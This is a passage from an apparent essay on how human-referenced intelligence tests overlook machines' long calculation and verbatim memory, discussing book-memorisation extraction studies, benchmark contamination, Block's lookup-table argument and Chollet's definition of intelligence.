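Models have since carried out less uniform calculations. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model execute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short string of digits and letters. The calculation took 196 steps, each depending on earlier results, and anyone can check the outcome exactly. The paper presents its result as evidence against the pessimistic reading of pⁿ. However, models' arithmetic on large numbers is unreliable, so the experiment requested each basic operation several times and compared the answers.

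The newest models still get worse as tasks get longer, at least outside arithmetic. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra's performance fell to roughly a fifth of its level on short tasks. Its performance stayed comparatively stable when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool that lets a model write and run code.

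### Whose ability it is

The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and may let it try again. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating the harness's contribution from the model's as an unsolved problem. In arithmetic, a model that fails to multiply fifteen-digit numbers on its own can multiply thousand-digit numbers if the harness gives it a calculator program.

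Shojaee and colleagues banned tools because they wanted to assess reasoning. They compare their test to a mathematics exam on which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly, because the teacher already knows the answers and is testing their understanding. This is a good reason to ban tools from a test of understanding, but there is less reason to ban them from a test of what a machine can do, particularly if the machine always comes with a calculator.

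Length can still cause errors when a model uses a tool. To multiply two 1,000-digit numbers with a calculator program, a model may have to copy 2,000 digits into it. If it miscopies one digit in 10,000, it will copy them all correctly only 82% of the time. The other 18% of the time, the calculator will correctly multiply the wrong numbers. Sinha and colleagues also point out that calling the right tools takes reliable execution. A harness that passes the numbers directly from a file would avoid the copying, but the result would then be partly due to the harness.

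It is most sensible to attribute an ability to the whole system tested, and the examiner should list the system's parts. Removing parts shows how much each contributes. The million correct moves in MAKER depended mainly on voting and on dividing the task into single moves, without which GPT-4.1-mini would have had practically no chance of success. Several more expensive models had similar error rates on single moves, so using one of them instead would have added little. But the voting needed a model that was usually right, because it could not have corrected random guesses.

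People should have the same help as the machine they are compared with, so a machine that uses many models voting should be compared with a team. Three people voting on every move of the twenty-disk puzzle might well finish without a mistake, but at five seconds a move and eight hours a day, they would need about six months.

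## Word-for-word memory of long texts

The Digit Span test of memory stops at eight or nine digits, but some people have recited tens of thousands of digits of pi. According to Guinness World Records' *most pi places memorised*, Rajveer Meena of India recited 70,000 decimal places in 2015. He wore a blindfold and took nearly ten hours, at about two digits a second. Yampolskiy's mention of 100,000 digits probably refers to Akira Haraguchi, a retired Japanese engineer who recited that many in front of witnesses in 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sure, a computer can calculate trillions of pi’s decimals* reported that Guinness had not officially verified his attempts.

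The Digit Span subtest would miss this skill even in a person. Chao Lu, who recited 67,890 digits of pi in 2005, has a normal digit span, so he would get an ordinary score. According to Science News' *Pi master's storied recall*, he linked pairs of digits to images of people and objects, then made up stories that each covered 500 to 1,000 digits. This method took intensive practice and is of little use when an examiner reads out nine digits and asks him to repeat them immediately.

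### How much text people can memorise

Many Muslims know the whole Qur'an, about 77,000 words of Arabic, by heart. The first Harry Potter novel has about as many words in English, although Arabic needs fewer words to say the same thing.

In 1917 the psychologist George Stratton reported that Jewish scholars known as Shass Pollaks had memorised the Babylonian Talmud down to the position of every word on the page. Futility Closet's *Pinpointing* (2010) quotes his account of a test in which someone put a pin on a word and asked the scholar which word was in the same spot on another page, such as page 38. They then pushed the pin through to that page to check, and the scholar was always right.

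*Shas Pollak*, a discussion on a forum for memory enthusiasts, says the scholars memorised more than 5,000 pages in twelve books. Two of the three eyewitnesses Stratton relied on said that the scholars had learned only the main text in the centre of each page, not the surrounding commentary. Eyewitness accounts are weaker evidence than a supervised pi recital, but if these are accurate, people can memorise at least 5,000 pages, about as many as in seventeen 300-page novels.

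Ian Hunter, a psychologist who wrote about lengthy verbatim recall in the 1980s, counted recall of 50 words or more as lengthy. He argued that people can recall that much word for word only where they have a written text to learn from. This is plausible, because without a text neither the reciter nor the listeners can tell whether the words have changed since the last recital.

All these people practised, often for years. People who have read or heard something only once remember far less of its wording. *Reconstructive Recall of Linguistic Style* describes experiments in which people remembered the content of a text but often paraphrased it. In *A test of verbatim memory*, Wagers cites some studies that found memory for exact words quite poor after other sentences had intervened, and others that found it survives in more natural settings. The disagreement is about single sentences, not about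 whether a listener could repeat a whole chapter.

An ordinary computer easily beats all these people. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, so a one-terabyte disk can hold more than three million novels of that length and return any of them exactly. After training, a language model's parameters sometimes encode a text closely enough for the model to reproduce it, even though the model does not store books as files.

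### Measuring what a model has memorised

To test whether a model has memorized a book, researchers give it the opening of a passage and check whether it continues with the exact words, because nobody can find the book by reading the model's parameters. But a model usually picks at random among several likely tokens, so it may get a passage right on one try and wrong on the next. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore computed the probability of the exact continuation.

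They took passages of 100 tokens, z₁ to z₁₀₀, and used the first 50 as the opening. The probability of the exact continuation is

p(z) = P(z₅₁ | z₁ … z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁ … z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁ … z₉₉),

where each factor is the chance that the model picks the book's next token, given all the tokens before it. The researchers don't have to generate anything to find this number. They run the model once over the real passage and read off the probability it assigns to each token. In these experiments the model chose among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so p(z) is zero if the book's next token is ever outside those 40.

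Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls 50 tokens, or about 37 words, the field's standard minimum. The probability of producing a whole passage, p(z), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. A 90% chance on every token gives only a 0.5% chance of all 50. The 2025 study counted a passage as memorised if p(z) was at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

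In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that LLaMa-1-13B has a 0.1431 probability of writing the exact 50-token continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, or about one in seven. The average probability per token is the fiftieth root of 0.1431, or about 96%. The chance of producing the continuation at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − 0.1431)ⁿ, which passes 95% at 20 tries.

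A researcher who always took the model's most probable token would have recorded a failure on this passage, because the resulting text differs slightly from the book. The model's chance of success rises from 14% to at least 72% if up to five tokens may be inserted, deleted or replaced.

To measure a whole book, the 2025 study moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. It then computed the book's coverage at a chosen probability τ:

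coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one continuation with p(z) ≥ τ, divided by all the characters in the book.

### Whole books in open-weight models

The study covered 14 open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. It tested them on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta used to train its LLaMA models. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

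Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. LLaMa-3.1-70B was the main exception. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% for *The Alchemist*, and it had memorised essentially all of *1984*. Its coverage of most books was still below 2%. The next table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors in the lawsuit.

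| Model | Book | p(z) at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| LLaMa-1-65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| LLaMa-1-65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia-12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia-12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

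Size does not explain all the variation between models. DeepSeek-V1-67B and Qwen-2.5-72B are about as big as LLaMa-3.1-70B, but their coverage of *The Alchemist* was only 4% and 6%. Repetition probably explains some of the variation between books. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. In this respect, a model's memory of a text is more like that of a person who has practised it for a long time than that of a person who has read it once.

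The length of the opening also matters. LLaMa-3.1-70B could continue about 12.5% of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens, and nearly 80% when given 800. People who have memorized a text also find it easier to continue from a long passage than from a few words.

To check whether a good model could simply guess the continuations, the researchers used four books published in 2025, after the LLaMa models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi-4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In one such book, Phi-4 could continue only famous passages that its training data probably included from other sources, such as verses from the King James Bible.

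To test whether a model can recite a whole book and not just short passages, the researchers gave LLaMa-3.1-70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from *Harry Potter*. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, with its output so far serving as the next prompt. At each step, the program kept the eight most probable versions of the text. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in details such as spacing and capitalization, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

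This recital is within the human range, since people who know the Qur'an have memorised about as many words. But LLaMa-3.1-70B has memorised far more than one book. The study estimates that it can continue about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, which contains nearly 200,000 books. That is as much text as almost 1,200 books. Some of it must be repeated material, such as copyright notices and popular quotations, but even if nine-tenths were, the rest would equal about 120 books, compared with seventeen for the Talmud scholars. The comparison favours the model, which gets a 50-token prompt for each passage and may need up to a thousand tries. A trained reciter would also be more reliable on any one text, so the model's advantage is in how much it has memorised.

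### What counts as memory

Requiring an exact match leaves out passages that most people would call memorised. In Cooper and colleagues' 2026 study of near-verbatim recall, LLaMa-2-70B fell below the threshold on 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* when the wording had to be exact, but passed when up to five token edits were allowed. For 80% of these passages, the probability of an exact match was zero. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash, which nobody could hear if a person recited the sentence.

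Counting very short matches, by contrast, overstates how much a model has memorised, because it can guess some of them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the model OLMo-2-32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written later. With ten-token continuations, the model got 7.5% of the old passages right and about 1.8% of the new ones. It cannot have memorised the new ones, so guessing could account for about a quarter of its apparent recall. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing could account for only about 5%.

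They turn this comparison into a test. Suppose researchers have N control passages that the model has never seen, and score each by the probability of its exact continuation. For a passage they suspect the model has memorised, they calculate

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small result means that hardly any unseen passage does as well, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. With 5,000 unseen passages as controls, the smallest possible result is 1 in 5,001.

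Each whole book was compared with a later one by the same author. The highest score for any passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older works, was taken as the limit of what guessing could achieve. By this standard, LLaMa-3.1-70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Some passages count as memorised under this method even though the model is very unlikely to produce them. If p(z) is 10⁻²¹, a person sampling the model a thousand times a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish memorised text from text that someone could realistically extract. With 100,000 tries per passage, they could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. This smaller figure is the better one to compare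 with human recall, because people get credit only for text they can produce.

### Memory and copying

A model can also reproduce a text because the text is in its input. In Cooper's example, a chatbot is given the first sentence of *Harry Potter* with the instruction "Repeat after me". It would get the sentence right whether or not it had been trained on the book. In a larger version of this test, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had a chat version of OLMo-2-32B repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others. It succeeded equally often with both, so the success rate doesn't show what is in the parameters.

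A model copying text from its input is like a person reading aloud from an open book, so an examiner who wants to test recall from the parameters has to keep the text out of the prompt. Copying a long input exactly is still useful, and people cannot do it after one hearing, but the model can look back at its input, as the models that took Digit Span could. A fair human comparison would be someone copying from a page, who would be slower than the model and make some mistakes but would not need to remember much.

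### Why tests for people miss it

Tests of human memory are too short to detect recall of this kind. At 150 words a minute, reciting the first Harry Potter novel would take between eight and nine hours, and one book would show only a tiny part of what LLaMa-3.1-70B has memorised. Examiners also prefer material that is new to everyone, because a person who had learned the chosen poem at school would have an unfair advantage. This excludes everything that a model has memorised in training.

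Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats were too short for a long recital. In an imitation test that allowed one, a long recital would reveal the machine. Reciting one famous text might not be enough, because some people have memorized the Qur'an. But a witness who could continue from any page the interrogator chose, in novel after novel, would almost certainly be a machine, or a person with a search engine. To pass, the machine should give the gist and perhaps misquote a well-known line, as people usually do.

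### When the model has seen the questions

Tests for people give a model no credit for knowing long texts, but its memory can still raise its score if the test questions were in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* compares such a model to a student who received the questions before the exam. Examiners rely on candidates not having seen the questions, and can usually keep new ones secret until the day of the exam. But researchers often publish their benchmarks, and developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include those benchmarks.

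A model might also have seen thousands of similar questions without seeing the ones on the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern. People also learn such patterns by practising on old exam papers, but few of them work through 10,000 questions.

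Some models can write out the test they are taking. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four open-weight models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the test's next questions and their answers, in order. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including HumanEval's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

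The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking a model's answer wrong if the model had recited the question. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 1.3. The new scores are too harsh in one way, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.7, which is surely not a fair measure of its programming. The new scores may be too generous in another way, since a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the whole question.

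Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the effect of memorisation by comparing models' scores on original questions and on paraphrases. A model that can solve a problem should do about equally well on both versions, so a higher score on the originals suggests that it has memorised their wording. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals, after a correction for paraphrases that were harder. Models trained only on the benchmarks' official practice questions showed no such advantage.

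Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models, all fairly old by now. The models ranked almost identically on the original questions and the paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that memorised questions raise scores but seldom change which model scores higher.

That is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for someone comparing models with people. If every model has seen the questions and gains ten points, their order stays the same, but the gain may lift some of them above a human baseline set by people who had not seen the questions. The ranking result alone also cannot show whether the public models had all memorised the questions to a similar degree or had hardly memorised them at all.

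*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested how much of a high score could come from memory, using a new set of problems written to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well as on GSM8K. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

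Training a model on the test itself can also help less than training it on far more examples without test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a small Qwen model and six benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 examples without test questions. It averaged 53.3% when the training data included three copies of every test question, so it had evidently not memorised most of the answers well enough to use them. It averaged 61.2% after training on 1.2 million examples without test questions.

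*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that researchers can rarely rule out contamination, so a high score is weaker evidence of a capability. It cites a review of 55 studies, which found that no method of detecting contamination was reliable in all circumstances. This is a good reason to distrust a high score on an old public test, but there is less reason to distrust one on new questions, which a model cannot have memorised.

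Recent models still lose points when researchers change familiar questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated a study that altered 89 programming tasks and updated the solutions to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both lost about a fifth of their original scores, but memory may not explain the whole drop, because the altered tasks may be inherently harder. Programmers who had never seen either version could settle that by attempting both.

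## Whether superhuman calculation and memory count as intelligence

A defender of human-referenced tests could admit that they miss extreme calculation and word-for-word recall, and reply that they ought to. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator or a hard disk is clever. As an argument, the reply goes like this:

1. An intelligence test should respond to intelligence and nothing else.
2. Exact calculation and word-for-word memory are not intelligence, however far they extend.
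3. An intelligence test that ignores them has therefore missed nothing that it should have found.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which covers both memory and calculation, and the best argument about memory does not work for calculation.

### A machine that converses from memory

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block developed the table of ready-made replies that Shannon and McCarthy had imagined. In his version, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks one of these conversations that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth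 sentence. Block suggests that the programmers might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give.

The machine would sound like an intelligent person for the whole hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. He writes that "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence." If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but he may hardly understand chess.

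The list would be impossibly long. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the length doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and a definition fails if an exception is even logically possible.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the table might be intelligent. If scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, another program could convert it into a table of its answers to every possible input, without anyone having to think up the replies. The table would be an optimised version of the original, so anyone who calls the original intelligent should say the same of the table. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence,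 but thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal processes.

McDermott's reply weakens Block's conclusion about the table but does little to show that memory itself is intelligence. If the table is intelligent, its intelligence comes from the program that produced it, and a table of random sentences would take just as much storage. LLaMa-3.1-70B wrote out *Harry Potter*, which is evidence that it had stored the book, but not that it could have written the book or followed the plot. The second premise is therefore hard to dispute for word-for-word recall on its own.

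### Calculation is not lookup

A table cannot easily replace calculation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. A table of every product of two ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. For thousand-digit numbers it would need about 10²⁰⁰⁰, far more than Block's list of conversations. Any real machine that reliably multiplies thousand-digit numbers must therefore follow some procedure.

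*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that separates the two cases. For a lookup table with m entries of b bits each, the measure is

log₂(m) / (m × b).

A table with a million ten-bit entries scores about 0.000002, and the score falls as the table grows. A machine like Block's, with 10⁴⁰⁰ stored replies, scores practically zero. But a 10,000-bit program that can multiply any two 1,000-digit numbers scores about 0.66, if the number of problems it can solve replaces m in the logarithm and its length replaces the table's size. That score may be too high for a calculator, but it shows that an argument against lookup tables does not automatically apply to calculation.

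A learning system can change from memorising answers to using a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The model first memorised answers, then learned a general method, and finally lost the parts that had stored the answers.

Large language models probably do some of both. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4 can seem like Block's thought experiment come to life. But no model can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it must produce most of its replies without looking them up, even if it has memorised many passages.

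### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A defender of the second premise can answer that following a procedure takes no intelligence either, because the person who devised it did the thinking. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes this argument about an engineer who solves one type of IQ question and writes the solution as a program. He says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

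Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the knowledge the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is the more intelligent. An ordinary calculator acquires no skill, so it has no intelligence by this definition, however many digits it can handle.

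"On the Measure of Intelligence" argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

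Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction using a graph of problem-solving ability over time. The height of the curve represents skill, and its slope represents the capacity to learn, which Wang thinks is closer to what people mean by intelligence. A calculator that scores 100 on an arithmetic test both this year and next is more skilled than a child who improves from 20 to 60, but the child has the greater capacity to learn.

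On this view, an examiner can't infer anything about a machine's intelligence from a correct thousand-digit product without knowing how the machine came to be able to produce it. A program would deserve no credit if its author had typed in the school method. A machine that worked out the method from ten short examples and then applied it to a thousand digits would deserve a great deal. Dziri and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model on 1.8 million multiplications and it failed on larger ones, so it would deserve very little.

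*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC benchmarks, which Chollet built on his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet himself offers the definition as a useful one for research, not as the "one true" definition, so it cannot by itself settle what the word means.

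### A standard that has moved

Calculation was a prized talent in Pascal's day but had lost its prestige by 1995, when Hayes and Ford thought simultaneous translation might soon become "merely mechanical" too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people redefine real intelligence whenever machines meet the old definition, to keep humans distinct. Chess, for example, became less important in discussions of intelligence after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

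According to Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, people already called calculation mechanical when it was done by other people. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour and decided to manufacture logarithms like pins. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight others broke them down into simple sums. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then each did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day.

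Prony had found that people with little mathematical education could do an enormous calculation if somebody else planned it well. Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, concluded that these workers' labour "may almost be termed mechanical" and proposed replacing them with machinery, though little suitable machinery existed at the time. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2020), Daston says that the early calculators worked badly and that Pascal advised people to check the results by hand. So wounded pride at being beaten by a machine cannot be the whole explanation for why people stopped treating calculation as a sign of intelligence.

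Chollet has another explanation for the change, which also applies to chess. Skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. Deep Blue's designers gave it the skill directly, so its skill was much weaker evidence of intelligence. People who dismissed its victory may have noticed that they had been relying on a sign of intelligence that works only for people.

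Applying the new standard to people as well is a fair way to tell such a correction from moving the goalposts. If multiplying eight-digit numbers is not intelligence, then Aaryan Shukla's record is not intelligence either, although learning to do it by the age of twelve may be. Chollet's definition implies this. Someone who calls Shukla a genius for his answers but dismisses identical answers because a machine gave them is not applying a consistent standard.

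### Memory and calculation as parts of intelligence

Psychologists already treat memory and number skills as parts of intelligence rather than as intelligence by themselves. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests of the past three decades follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places general intelligence above a set of broad abilities and dozens of narrow ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from the literature on this theory, including short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, quantitative knowledge and processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory for machines and included arithmetic and working memory among the abilities they score.

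The strongest objection to counting superhuman calculation and memory as intelligence is that arithmetic and digit-span subtests work for people because human abilities correlate. People who do well on one subtest tend to do well on others, so a person's digit span helps predict their other abilities. A calculator can be perfect at arithmetic and useless at everything else, and Wang notes that a computer system can score highly without being able to learn. But if arithmetic subtests mean little for machines because the correlation is missing, vocabulary and reasoning subtests might mean little for the same reason.

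Memory and accuracy also affect what conclusions a reasoner can reach. Suppose a historian wants to find contradictions among 1,000 documents. Comparing all 499,500 pairs at one minute each would take about four years of working days, and doing the same for a million documents would take about four million years. The error rate matters as much as the speed, because one false alarm in every thousand comparisons would produce about 500 imaginary contradictions in the small collection and 500 million in the large one. A machine with exact memory and a very low error rate could find contradictions that no historian would discover.

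The objection that this is ordinary reasoning done faster is correct, since a person could compare any single pair of documents, but a conclusion that nobody could reach in a lifetime is still new in practice. A better objection is that recognising a contradiction takes more than memory. The machine must also understand the documents, and Block's machine illustrates how little storage would contribute without that understanding.

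Even Chollet says that his definition of intelligence encompasses memory, and he attributes people's trouble with ten-digit multiplication to their limited working memory. A player would probably need fewer moves in the games of *ARC-AGI-3* if it remembered every earlier position exactly and could work out the consequences of many possible moves. Exceptional memory and calculation could therefore improve the score, at least up to the cap, on a test designed to measure how efficiently a system learns.

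### Paper, computers and built-in abilities

If memory and calculation are parts of intelligence, it becomes harder to say where a person's intelligence ends. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it on paper, and with a computer they can multiply thousand-digit numbers. The person and the computer can do more together than the person can alone, but it would be odd to say that using the computer made the person more intelligent. Chollet accepts that such aids make people somewhat more general, and Hayes and Ford thought that building them was a better goal for AI than replacing people.

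A machine with superhuman calculation and memory built in has no advantage over a person with a laptop on one long multiplication, but it has a large advantage when thinking and calculating have to alternate. Suppose a problem takes 100,000 short calculations, and the solver has to judge each result before choosing the next calculation. A person who needs ten seconds to read each result and type the next calculation would take about seven working weeks, while a machine that needs a hundredth of a second would take about 17 minutes.

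The person could catch up by writing a program that also makes the judgements, but only if they could state in advance how to make them. When they cannot, a system that combines judgement, memory and calculation has an advantage. Calling calculation "just a tool" is therefore reasonable when a person has a single sum to do, but less so when a machine calculates at every step of its thinking.

### Whether human intelligence is general

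People use their own minds as the model of intelligence, which may make the second premise seem obvious too. Yampolskiy argues that this model is narrower than it looks. He imagines a company whose newly announced AI fails to multiply 317 by 913 or to remember a phone number. The company explains that its AI is at the human level, and that most people cannot do those things either.

He uses a strict definition of generality, under which an agent must be able to learn anything another agent can learn. Machines can learn some tasks that no person could learn efficiently, so people are not general by this definition. One of his examples comes from Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher. If a surgeon connected the roughly one million fibres of a baby's optic nerve to the brain in a random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring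 fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. An artificial network in which every input connects to every unit would learn equally well whether its inputs were scrambled or in their usual order.

The definition is so strict that perhaps nothing meets it. Yampolskiy notes that people cannot learn animals' "languages" and animals cannot learn chess, so neither is general. He also suggests that, averaged over all possible problems, AI may already be smarter than any person. This is doubtful because the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet also discusses, implies that all problem-solving methods do equally well if every possible problem counts the same. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a program that does this is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies. To rank people and machines, somebody has to decide which problems count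 for more, as Legg and Hutter do in their measure of intelligence.

When LeCun made a similar case against human generality, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis objected that such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "in fact extremely general" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*). LeCun and his co-authors answered that a brain covers only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems and that people cannot perceive their own blind spots. According to Webull, LeCun conceded that a brain could in theory carry out any computation, but said it was highly inefficient at most of them.

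This dispute is partly about the word "general", as LeCun said. People can learn a remarkable range of things but are very bad at long calculations. Chollet accepts both points. He still wants to measure machines against people, because tasks that matter to people are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess for now. But he describes the goal as "human-like" intelligence and says that very different kinds could exist and have value. His position supports a narrower second premise, that long calculation and recall contribute little to human-like intelligence, but leaves open whether they could be important to another kind.

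### Measuring intelligence and revealing ability

Even if the objection succeeds and neither ability has anything to do with intelligence, a good intelligence test may still leave an examiner with no idea how many digits a machine can multiply or how many books it can recite. This is not a flaw in the test, since a hearing test is not flawed for failing to measure eyesight. But an examiner who needs to know about these abilities has to test them separately, just as an airline has to order an eye test to find out whether a pilot can see the runway.

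The objection concerns whether a test measures intelligence, which is a separate question from whether the test reveals what a system can do. If Block is right, his machine has no intelligence, yet it can hold any sensible conversation for an hour. A judge who learned how it worked would change their mind about whether it thinks but would have no reason to revise their view of what it can say. Likewise, a publisher has reason to worry about a model that can reproduce a novel, even if recitation takes no intelligence.

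Yampolskiy argues that an AI can be dangerous without being general, because it only needs to surpass people in a few strategic domains. A program that recovers passwords from the sound of typing might score zero on an IQ test and still be a serious threat to a bank. Wang proposes measuring skill and learning separately, which would let an examiner accept Chollet's definition and still record skill.

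The first premise is also a problem for the imitation test. If an intelligence test should respond only to intelligence, and calculation is not intelligence, then calculating well should neither help nor hurt a machine's result. In an imitation test, it hurts the result. That penalty would be fair if the aim were to measure how normal the machine seems, as in Kabbach's reading of Turing, but the objection cannot justify it in a test of intelligence.

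The complaint against human-referenced tests is therefore strongest when people treat a score as a summary of everything a machine can do. GPT-5's 57% under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme may be a reasonable estimate of how close it comes to an educated adult's abilities, but the score does not show that the model can keep a running total for about 2,000 steps. Morris and colleagues can reasonably class a calculator as "No AI", but anyone who wants to multiply thousand-digit numbers still has to check whether the calculator can do it.

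## Answers that can be checked without a human standard

An examiner can test whether a machine multiplies thousand-digit numbers correctly without finding a person who can do the same, as long as there is some way to check the product. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes the effort of making a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Any of the three can be the hardest, and he blames much of the trouble with AI tests on a failure to distinguish them. If problems get harder to solve but stay easy to check, a test can measure an ability far beyond the human range.

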